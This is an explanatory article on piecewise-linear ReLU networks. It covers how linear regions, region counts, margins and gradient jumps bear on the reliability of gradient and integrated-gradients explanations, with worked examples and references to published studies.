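# Piecewise-linear networks and the reliability of local explanations

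## Linear regions and local explanations

A piecewise-linear neural network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at their edges. On each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, and the weights change from one piece to the next. A local explanation describes how the input features matter for a model's output at one particular input. Many common ones report the weights of a single piece or average the weights of several, so their reliability depends on the geometry of the pieces and on whether the inputs the reader cares about are near the one explained.

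### From units to linear regions

Piecewise-linear networks are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a number z. It outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and off for that input.

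Fixing the pattern removes everything nonlinear from the network, because each unit that is on outputs its weighted sum unchanged and each unit that is off outputs zero. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, substitute each layer's outputs into the next. The first layer's outputs are linear in the input x, apart from constants. The second layer's weighted sums are linear in those outputs, and therefore in x, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The network's output is then exactly f(x) = Tx + t, where T is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros in the rows that belong to off units, and t is the constant that results from the biases. In a classifier that ends with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, this formula holds for the scores.

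The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. The pattern specifies, for each unit, whether its weighted sum is positive. For a unit in the first layer, this condition is a linear inequality in x, so the inputs that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat surface, in a half-space. The same is true for a unit in a later layer as long as the earlier units keep their states, because its weighted sum is then also linear in x. The region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that these regions are convex for every ReLU network.

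Hanin and Rolnick also criticize the literature, with some justification, for using the term loosely. They reserve "linear region" for a connected area in which the gradient never jumps. Such an area need not be convex, and it can contain many activation patterns, for instance when a whole layer is off and the patterns of the other layers no longer affect the output. For typical weights, though, most patterns have distinct gradients, so the number of linear regions is nearly the same as the number of activation patterns. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, define a linear region by its set of active units, as above.

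A region boundary is a surface where some unit switches between zero and positive activation (*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, 2024). First-layer boundaries are flat, while those of later layers bend where they meet the boundary of an earlier unit. Networks of practical size have too many regions to inspect one at a time.

### A network with two units

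Two inputs and two hidden units are enough to see how this works:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = 2h1 − h2

The lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern. The last column gives the gradient, which lists the output's rate of change with respect to each feature.

| h1 | h2 | Region | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3x2 − 2 | (1, 3) |
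| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | (2, 2) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

At the input (0.8, 0.7), both units are on, with h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.1, so the output is 0.9. The gradient is (1, 3), and a reader who takes it as a ranking of importance will conclude that x2 matters three times as much as x1.

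The inputs (0.751, 0.749) and (0.749, 0.751) lie on either side of the line x1 = x2. At the first, the output is 0.998 and the gradient is still (1, 3). At the second, the output is 1.000 and the gradient is (2, 2). Changing each feature by 0.002 therefore changes the output by 0.002 and makes the gradient weight the two features equally.

The output cannot jump at a boundary, because a unit switches on or off exactly where its weighted sum is zero, and both states give the same value there. Neighbouring linear functions therefore agree along the boundary they share, as Huchette and colleagues note. Their slopes can differ, however, so the gradient can jump even though the output is continuous. Comparing only the outputs at two nearby points on opposite sides of a boundary would not reveal that the explanation had changed between them.

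Not all current models are piecewise linear. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests image classifiers of both kinds. ResNet101 is piecewise linear, while ViT-Base has smooth activations, so its gradient changes gradually.

### Gradients, reference points and completeness

An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input feature a number. The simplest is the gradient explanation, which lists the entries of the gradient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) uses an early version, in which the explanation of a two-class decision is the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class, evaluated at the input.

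Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that people explain a linear model's prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. A network's gradient is the natural analogue of these coefficients, and multiplying each of its components by the matching feature value gives an attribution called gradient times input. At (0.8, 0.7) it gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to x1 and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to x2. These add up to 2.9, but the output is 0.9. The difference of −2 is the region's constant t, which belongs to neither feature.

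Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more serious objection using the one-variable, one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the gradient explanation assigns no importance to the only feature. A zero gradient can also mislead when the output changes close to the input, since a small displacement from a flat region may switch a unit on. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) works through such a case. In the two-unit network, the gradient at (0.2, 0.3) is (0, 0), but raising x1 to 0.4 lowers the output to −0.1.

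Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, requires a reference point, which many papers call the baseline. This is the input against which the attribution measures everything, such as an all-black image for an image classifier. The method follows the straight line from the reference point x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies each entry by the change in that feature:

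IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a piecewise-linear network, the integral is a weighted average of the gradients in the regions the line crosses, with each region weighted by the length of line inside it. With (0, 0) as the reference point for (0.8, 0.7), h2 is on along the whole line, and h1 switches on two-thirds of the way, where x1 + x2 reaches 1. The gradient is (−1, 1) for the first two-thirds of the line and (1, 3) for the last third, which averages to (−1/3, 5/3). Multiplying these components by 0.8 and 0.7 gives about −0.27 for x1 and 1.17 for x2.

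These two numbers sum to 0.9, the output at (0.8, 0.7) minus the output at (0, 0). The requirement that attributions sum to this difference is called completeness, and integrated gradients meets it for any reference point, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the one-ReLU example, the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, the full change in output.

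Completeness constrains only the total, which can be divided in many ways. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from further axioms that their method was the only one of its type to satisfy them all. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave new justifications for the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, with completeness still among the axioms. Even a sound uniqueness proof does not determine which reference point to use, and that choice can change the attribution considerably.

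### Which question the numbers answer

For the same network at the same input, the gradient explanation gives x1 the value +1 and integrated gradients gives it −0.27. Both values are calculated correctly. They differ because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in x1 at that input, while integrated gradients measures how much x1 contributes to the change in output along a path from a baseline to that input.

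The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input. Raising x1 from 0.8 to 0.81 raises the output by 0.01, as a slope of 1 implies. The negative number measures the effect over the whole path from (0, 0). For most of that path h1 is off, so x1 acts only through h2, which the network subtracts.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the ranking of inputs can depend on the question asked, even when the model is linear and fully understood. In their example, a person's capital in ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The second investment is the better place for the next dollar, since each dollar there adds almost ten times as much to the final capital. But the first investment accounts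 for $105,000 of the eventual $115,000, so it ranks higher when the question is where the money came from.

The slope at a point can mispredict the effect of a large change. Suppose x1 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while x2 stays at 0.7. The slope at the starting point implies an output of 0.3, but the true output is 0 because both units switch off along the way. In a linear model, the slope would have given the right answer. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and three related methods predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same attributions.

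People who ask why a model gave some output usually have an alternative output in mind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the reference point as the answer to "Compared to what?" and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. A counterfactual explanation states the alternative explicitly. In an example from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), a Mr. Smith learns that he would have received his loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. This is a claim about a second input, and the slope at his actual income establishes it only if the model stays linear over the whole 10,000 euros.

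### Realistic inputs and unusual ones

Explanations that use large changes or reference points rely on the model's outputs for inputs that may never occur. For example, most arrays of pixel values look like static, and very few look like photographs. Researchers assume that realistic inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional set, which they call the data manifold. Off-distribution inputs are unlike those the model was trained on.

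Suppose that in every training example for the two-unit network, x2 equals x1 − 0.1 and x1 is between 0.3 and 1. The data manifold is then a line in the plane. The input (0.8, 0.7) lies on this line, but the reference point (0, 0) and all the points between the two do not, so integrated gradients averages gradients at points where the training data did not constrain the network. An input can also be on the line but off-distribution, such as (5, 4.9), which is far outside the training range. Sundararajan and colleagues note that in practice, when an experimenter alters pixels and the score drops, the reason may be that the pixels mattered or only that the altered image is unlike any in the training data.

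### What people who oversee AI systems need

Oversight means people deciding whether to rely on an AI system's output, correct it, or stop the system. The EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the output and halt the system. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and the Act mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" for this. The duties apply from December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to the annotated *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents site.

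A local explanation seems well suited to helping a human overseer check an individual decision. It might show, for example, that a loan refusal rested on a postcode. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes broader efforts by evaluators to interpret models' internal computations, either to find risks or to argue more convincingly that a model is safe, but adds that such methods were not yet common or known to compete with other evaluation techniques. It also warns that human overseers tend to trust AI systems more than they should. An explanation that looks sensible but holds only in a small part of the input space could easily increase that misplaced trust.

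The inputs that worry overseers most are often ones that nobody has examined. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that a harmful output can be rare enough to escape testing and still occur at deployment scale. Schwarzer and Niekum add that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs alone can succeed. A gradient at a common input has the same limitation, because it describes the network only within that input's linear region, and the rare input is probably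 in a different one.

People sometimes create rare inputs deliberately. The International AI Safety Report mentions a collection of more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each an input designed to make a model break its developer's rules. The person who supplies an explanation can also have a stake in it. Bordt and colleagues contrast a company that helps doctors detect skin cancer, which wants its explanations to be useful, with a bank that has refused a loan and would rather not be challenged. If that bank had used the two-unit network to score an applicant at (0.8, 0.7), it could cite the gradient to report that x1 counted in the applicant's favour, or cite integrated gradients from (0, 0) to report that x1 counted against the applicant, and its arithmetic would be correct in both cases.

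## Counts of linear regions in trained networks

The two-unit network has four linear regions. A network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns, which is a 58-digit number for a small digit classifier with 192 units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that networks have far fewer regions than the maximum, both before and after training, along the lines and planes where researchers can count them. If real networks had close to the maximum, a local explanation would describe only a tiny part of the model.

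### The largest possible number

Often no choice of weights can reach the limit of 2^N regions. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven parts, not 2^3 = 8. In general, n flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) parts, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the maximum number of regions for a network with d inputs and a single hidden layer of n units.

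Depth raises the maximum number of regions, because the boundary of a later unit can bend and cross the same line several times. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) proves that the maximum is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) for a network with one input and layers of n₁ to n_L units, if every layer has at least three units. Three layers of 64 units can therefore divide a line into up to 65³ = 274,625 pieces, compared with 193 for one layer of 192 units.

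A construction by Telgarsky (2015) produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units, so 64 units are enough for more than a million teeth. A few units compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. When the output of one tent becomes the input of another, that input covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once going up and once coming down, so the combined function has two teeth. Each further tent doubles the number of teeth.

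A tooth folds again, though, only if it is high enough to reach the next unit's threshold. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, the number of pieces dropped severely. At the other extreme, a network whose weights and biases are all zero has a single region. We can therefore infer very little about how many regions a network has from its architecture alone.

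### Why a typical network has far fewer

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for random weights and biases, the expected number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the length of the segment times the number of units. On average, then, the count does not grow exponentially with depth, as it would if each layer multiplied the number of regions that the previous layers made.

Following a single unit along the segment shows why. Let z be the unit's weighted sum without the bias, which is a continuous function made of straight pieces. The unit switches wherever z crosses a level set by the bias. Suppose the segment has length 1 and the slope of z is about 1 in size, as sensible initial weights ensure. Then z moves up and down by about 1 in total, however many kinks it has. If the bias is equally likely to put the level anywhere in a range of width 1, z crosses it at most about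 once on average. A very jagged z can cross some levels many times, but it must then miss others.

Each unit thus adds a roughly constant number of pieces, whichever layer it is in. This argument does not apply to the sawtooth, because its slopes grow with depth. Fitting 2^n teeth of height 1 into a unit interval requires slopes of 2^(n+1), which ordinary initial weights do not produce.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, work out the constant for networks with one input, wide layers, and Gaussian weights and biases. At position t on the line, the expected number of switches per unit length, for a unit in layer ℓ, approaches

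ρ_ℓ(t) = √(A_ℓ B_ℓ) / (π(A_ℓ + B_ℓ t²))

Here A_ℓ + B_ℓ t² is the variance of the unit's weighted sum at t, including the bias, and B_ℓ is the variance of its slope. The density is highest at t = 0 and integrates to exactly 1 over the whole line, so over a very long interval the formula gives about one switch per unit in every layer. Nearly all these switches change the network's gradient, because a switch can leave it unchanged only if some later layer is entirely off, which has probability 2^−64 for a layer of 64 units.

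### Measurements on MNIST

These theorems describe random networks, and training could in principle move the weights towards something like the sawtooth. To check, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each network classified between 95% and 98% of the test images correctly.

In each of six runs, they took 100 lines, each through the origin and a randomly chosen training image, and counted the regions along each line exactly. The method works through the network one layer at a time. On any piece of the line where no unit in the earlier layers changes state, the weighted sum of each unit in the next layer is linear, so it crosses zero at most once, and a simple equation gives the crossing point. Cutting the line at these points in every layer finds every piece, however short. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) also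 set out this method as an algorithm in *Expressivity Saturation*.

Before training, the number of regions along a line was very close to N. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again. Over 20 passes through the data, it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

This applies directly to integrated gradients. If black pixels have the value zero, the all-black reference image is the origin, and the path from it to a digit is part of one of these lines. In a network with 192 units, the method would then average at most about 200 different gradients, although the architecture allows 274,625.

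A plane crosses many more regions than a line. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, Hanin and Rolnick took the plane through three training images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and calculated every region boundary inside a square around them. They expected on the order of N² regions, about 40,000, and their count agreed. An earlier upper bound by Montúfar (2017), which Serra and colleagues quote, would allow about 9 billion regions in a plane for this architecture.

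Hanin and Rolnick also prove that, for a random network, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by N. The total area of the boundaries grows in proportion to N, so the inputs within ε of a boundary fill a volume of about ε times N. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/N, these inputs fill only part of the space, and the remaining inputs are all at least ε from any boundary.

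The measured distances agree well with this. The team evaluated 10,000 random points whose mean and variance matched the MNIST images, and averaged the results over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, or 0.002 to 0.008 for 192 units. Real training and test images gave similar results. The distances of individual points vary much more than these averages, spreading over many orders of magnitude in a network with four layers of 16 units.

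The distances to the nearest region boundary rose early in training and then shrank, while the counts along lines fell and then rose. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that networks first learn broad patterns, with large regions, and later fit individual examples with smaller ones, but they call this speculation. Their networks were small, and the task was easy.

### Exact counts and sampled ones

Lines and planes cover only a small part of the 784-dimensional input space. Serra and colleagues counted all the regions in the box of possible MNIST images, where every pixel is between 0 and 1, but only for networks with 22 hidden units in two layers. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer program, a system of equations and inequalities in which some variables can take any value and others only 0 or 1. Each hidden unit has a 0-or-1 variable for its state, which the constraints tie to the sign of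 the unit's weighted sum. A solver then lists every combination of states that some image in the box can produce, including those whose regions are too small to find by sampling.

The number of linear regions depends heavily on how the 22 units are divided between the layers, because a narrow early layer limits the count however wide the later layers are. If the first layer has one unit and the second has 21, the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is only 23 regions, since everything after the first layer depends on a single number. If the first layer has 21 units and the second has one, the bound is 4,194,303, one less than 2²². Serra and colleagues trained ten networks for each arrangement and found the same kind of asymmetry in the actual counts.

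These networks also show why modest counts along lines do not imply a modest total. Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb for the whole input space is the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. With 22 units and 784 inputs, this is far above the maximum possible count of 2²², so it does not narrow the range of possible totals.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, handle larger networks by keeping the number of inputs small. Their search starts in one region and solves a linear program for each unit to check whether that unit's boundary forms one of the region's sides. It then crosses each side into the neighbouring region and repeats the procedure until it finds no new regions. Even so, they could not finish the search for two networks with 128 units and stopped both after 8 million regions. One network was trained on Californian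 house prices, and the other worked on a ten-dimensional internal representation of photographs.

Sampling takes much less computation. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (Dhayalkar, 2025) studies a graph with a node for each activation pattern and a link between any two patterns that differ in one unit. To build it, Dhayalkar evaluated networks with two inputs on a grid of 100,000 points and recorded the distinct patterns. The paper describes no training, so its numbers are best read as estimates for random networks.

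| Study | Hidden units | Area searched | Method | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | 3 layers of 64 | Square in a plane through three images | Exact | About 40,000 |
| Gaines and Bi | 4 layers of 16 | All of a 4-dimensional space | Exact | About 624,000 |
| Gaines and Bi | 4 layers of 16 | All of a 5-dimensional space | Exact | About 5.03 million |
| Dhayalkar | 3 layers of 64 | Square from −1 to 1 on both inputs | Grid | About 2,910 |
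| Dhayalkar | 4 layers of 128 | Square from −1 to 1 on both inputs | Grid | About 7,062 |

A grid misses every region that contains no grid point, so Dhayalkar's figures are lower bounds. The shortfall is probably substantial for the largest network, which has four layers of 128 units. Its complete graph should be connected, since a path between any two regions normally crosses one boundary at a time, but the sampled graph split into 4.4 pieces on average. Going from 64 to 128 units per layer also multiplied the estimate by only 2.2, whereas growth proportional to N² would have multiplied it by four. Undercounting may not explain the whole gap between 2,910 and 40,000 regions for the two networks with 192 units, because they also differ in their training and in the area searched.

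Sampling becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows. Qi and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero and LeCun (2024) that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) instead add random constraints to the mixed-integer program, each of which removes about half of the activation patterns. If some pattern usually remains after r constraints, the network probably has at least about 2^r regions. This method is considerably faster than exact counting and gives results of a similar order of magnitude.

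### What counts as one region

Reported counts can also differ because researchers define a region differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in common use and reported that confusion between them had led to minor flaws in earlier papers. The broadest definition counts every activation pattern that occurs, even at a single point. The narrowest counts only distinct linear functions, so all inputs that share a function belong to one region, even if they are far apart. The other four fall between these and differ on whether a region must be convex, connected or full-dimensional.

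A network can have more activation patterns than linear functions. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x. Its first unit is on for positive inputs, its second is on for negative inputs, and both are off at x = 0. It therefore has three activation patterns, two of which cover more than a single point, but only one linear function. The gradient is the same on both sides of zero, even though the pattern changes.

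Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. An efficient method could be used to efficiently count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. For networks with three or more hidden layers, approximating the number of regions within an exponential factor is also NP-hard.

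Their proof for two hidden layers is also relevant to explanations. It converts a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside tiny cubes around the inputs that satisfy the formula. If no input satisfies the formula, the network is zero everywhere and has one region. The gradient outside the cubes is zero in either case, so no number of gradient explanations computed there could reveal whether a cube exists. These are worst-case results, and Stargalla and colleagues note that counting regions may be easier for networks trained in the ordinary way.

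### Density near the data

A count over the whole input space includes regions that no realistic input will enter. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, instead measure the density of boundaries near the data. They add a little random noise to every bias, divide the expected area of boundary inside a small ball around an input by the ball's volume, and take the limit as the ball shrinks. The average of this limit over the data distribution is the local complexity. The noise makes this measure less sensitive than a raw count to arrangements of boundaries that a slight change in the biases would destroy.

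Patel and Montúfar prove that, apart from some correction terms, local complexity puts an upper bound on the average size of the network's gradient over the data. The function should therefore be flat near the data when the density of boundaries there is low. The bound also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change, which varies during training, so local complexity and gradient size do not always rise and fall together.

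In one experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, both the local complexity and the average gradient dropped while the network became more robust to adversarial changes. Hanin and Rolnick saw no such drop, but their measurements ended after 20 passes through the data.

Özkan and Hirsch found that training can also move boundaries. They trained networks on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which records measurements of benign and malignant tumours, and counted switches along straight segments between held-out cases. Training reduced the number of switches between two cases of the same class and increased it between cases of different classes. Someone who looked only at the total could easily miss this shift. It is a difficulty for counterfactual explanations because they usually cross from one class to the other,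 where the gradient changes most often.

### What a count says about explanations

The number of regions along a path limits how many different gradients an explanation has to summarize there, but it does not measure how much those gradients differ. A network can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with 1,000 equal pieces, whose slopes rise from about 0 to about 2 in steps of 0.002. A gradient explanation computed in one piece is almost correct in the next. By contrast, the network 100 × ReLU(x − 0.5) has two regions, with a gradient of 0 in one and 100 in the other, so an explanation computed in either region is useless in the other.

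A low count also does not show that a network has learned something simple. Qi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce random labels. When they made the task harder by adding examples, the networks formed markedly fewer regions, although the architecture, and therefore the maximum count, had not changed. In the most difficult cases, the drop often coincided with a failure to form a useful decision boundary. Such a network has few distinct gradients, and these describe a model that has failed to learn its task.

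## How far an explanation holds and what changes at a boundary

Inside a linear region, a gradient explanation is exact. How well it applies to a nearby input depends on the distance to the nearest region boundary and on how much the gradient changes there. Both quantities have short formulas. In trained networks the distances are tiny, but crossing one boundary often changes the gradient only a little.

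### The distance to the nearest boundary

The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest region boundary. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derive a formula for it. Because weighted sums are linear inside a region, unit j has, for any x′ in the same region as x,

zⱼ(x′) = zⱼ(x) + ∇zⱼ · (x′ − x)

where ∇zⱼ is the gradient of the unit's weighted sum with respect to the input features. The unit switches where this expression reaches zero. Moving a distance s straight along ∇zⱼ changes the sum by s times ||∇zⱼ||, the length of the gradient, and no other direction changes it faster. The shortest route to the unit's boundary therefore has length |zⱼ| / ||∇zⱼ||. The region ends at the first boundary in any direction, so the margin is the smallest of these lengths:

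margin(x) = minⱼ |zⱼ| / ||∇zⱼ||

This is exact even for units in later layers, because their boundaries never bend inside the region.

For the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.7), the weighted sum of h1 is 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the distance to its boundary is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. For h2, the sum is 0.1 and the gradient is (1, −1), so the distance is 0.1/√2, or about 0.071. The margin is the smaller distance, 0.071, and the nearest boundary point is (0.75, 0.75). The network's gradient is (1, 3) everywhere within this margin.

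A unit's weighted sum alone is a poor guide to the input's distance from the unit's boundary, because that distance also depends on the length of the sum's gradient. If the sum is 0.01 and the gradient has length 0.001, the boundary is at a distance of 10.

Measuring distance differently changes only the denominator, as Croce and colleagues found at about the same time. If one feature changes at a time, the denominator is the largest absolute value in ∇zⱼ, and the example network tolerates a change of 0.1. If all features can change at once, each by up to the same amount, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values, and the network tolerates a change of only 0.05 in each.

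The gradient cannot change within the margin, but it may stay the same beyond it, because neighbouring activation patterns occasionally share a gradient.

### Margins on MNIST

The formula requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and backpropagation, the usual method, would have to run once per unit. Lee and colleagues instead hold the activation pattern fixed, which makes the network linear. They then feed it an all-zero input and, for each feature, an input with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting a unit's sum for the all-zero input from its sum for a feature's input gives the unit's slope with respect to that feature. For MNIST this takes 785 forward passes, which can run in parallel. The method made a training step that uses these gradients about 12 times faster.

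One study measured a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons, which classified 98% of the test images correctly. All 10,000 test images fell in separate regions, and no two had the same gradients. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the median distance from an image to the nearest region boundary was 0.0006, about what Hanin and Rolnick's average distances would suggest for 1,200 neurons. On the same scale, two MNIST digits are usually several units apart.

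The figure of 0.0006 applies to the worst combination of pixel changes. If only one pixel changes, the median image stays in its region for changes of up to 0.0053, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness. For a quarter of the images, the limit is 0.0022 or less, so a single step in the wrong pixel can move them out of their region.

Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. Maximizing the margin directly is difficult because only the nearest unit affects it at any moment and the ratio becomes unstable when a gradient is small. They therefore penalized each unit separately for the squared length of its gradient and for any weighted sum between −1 and 1. A unit that avoids both penalties has its boundary far from the training images.

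| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 test images | Median margin | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| For larger regions | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| For larger regions, stronger setting | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

The median margin rose about 15-fold in one network with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold in another that lost one percentage point. In the first network, images that shared a region always showed the same digit. In the second, some regions contained similar-looking images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. A larger region makes an explanation apply more widely, but it can also mean that the network no longer uses a distinction that matters.

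The same team trained a network to recognize speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. They calculated how far each value in a recording could move up or down, with the others fixed, before the gradient might change. Intervals like these would be useful with any gradient explanation because they specify where it applies. The penalty roughly tripled the median margin at equal accuracy, although the team chose the settings using the test data.

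### How many regions a ball can touch

After finding the margin, we can ask how many linear regions are near the input. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) bound this number for a ball of radius r around the input. Layer by layer, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how much each unit's weighted sum can change inside the ball. If the limit is smaller than the absolute value of the sum at the input, the unit cannot switch on or off. If C units might switch, the ball touches at most 2^C regions.

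In the two-unit network, a ball of radius 0.05 around (0.8, 0.7) reaches neither boundary, so C is 0 and the ball is inside one region. At radius 0.1, only h2 can switch, and the bound of two regions is exact. At radius 0.357, both units can switch, so the bound is four, but the ball touches only three regions. It crosses both boundaries but stops just short of (0.5, 0.5), where they meet and the fourth region begins.

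In deep networks the bound can be much too high, because the algorithm adds up the largest possible changes from earlier layers as if they could all occur together. Zhu and colleagues ran a small experiment on images of the digits 0 and 4, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, with a radius of 0.4. During training, the average bound fell and then rose, while the distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. Balls around training images also tended to have higher bounds than balls around arbitrary points, so a count taken at random points could be too low for the inputs that matter.

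### The jump in the gradient

Suppose an input crosses a boundary at a point where only unit j has a weighted sum of zero. Every other unit's sum is positive or negative there, and because the sums vary continuously, none of them changes sign nearby, so only unit j switches. Gaines and Bi build on this fact, which holds for all but a negligible set of weights.

With the other units' states fixed, the output on both sides of the boundary is

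f(x) = r(x) + aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ(x))

Here r(x) is a linear function plus a constant, and it includes everything that does not pass through unit j. The unit's downstream weight, aⱼ, is how much the network's output rises when the unit's output rises by one. If there are more layers between the unit and the network's output, aⱼ is a sum over all routes to the output through units that are on.

The gradient of the output is ∇r + aⱼ∇zⱼ when unit j is on and ∇r when it is off. The gradient therefore jumps by aⱼ∇zⱼ at the boundary, which is the downstream weight times the unit's input gradient. The size of the jump is |aⱼ| × ||∇zⱼ||.

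The jump in the gradient is also perpendicular to the boundary. The sum zⱼ is zero everywhere on the boundary, so ∇zⱼ has no component along it. The jump is a multiple of ∇zⱼ, so it has no component along the boundary either, and slopes in those directions are the same on both sides.

In the two-unit network, h2 has a gradient of (1, −1) and a downstream weight of −1, so it contributes (−1, 1) to the network's gradient when it is on. Switching it off changes the network's gradient from (1, 3) to (1, 3) − (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which matches the table of regions. The slope along the boundary, in the direction (1, 1), is 4 on both sides (1 + 3 and 2 + 2), while the slope across it, in the direction (1, −1), changes from −2 to 0.

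For MNIST, 783 of 784 independent directions therefore keep their slope at each crossing. Every entry of an attribution can still change, because the entries are slopes along the feature axes, which rarely run parallel to a boundary. In the example, both entries changed although the crossing affected only one of the two independent directions in the plane.

A jump in the gradient has little immediate effect on predictions of the output. Just past the boundary, the old linear function's error equals the size of the jump times the perpendicular distance from the boundary. At (0.749, 0.751), the formula from the region around (0.8, 0.7) gives 1.002, and the true output is 1.000.

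A region usually has many sides, each with its own jump. Gaines and Bi prove that the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Every region also has at least min(d, n) neighbours, where n is the number of first-layer units. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, every region therefore has at least 300 neighbours, and the average is at most 1,568. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

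Along a path, the jumps add up. The gradient at the end is the gradient at the start plus one term for each crossing:

∇f(end) = ∇f(start) + Σ (±aⱼ∇zⱼ)

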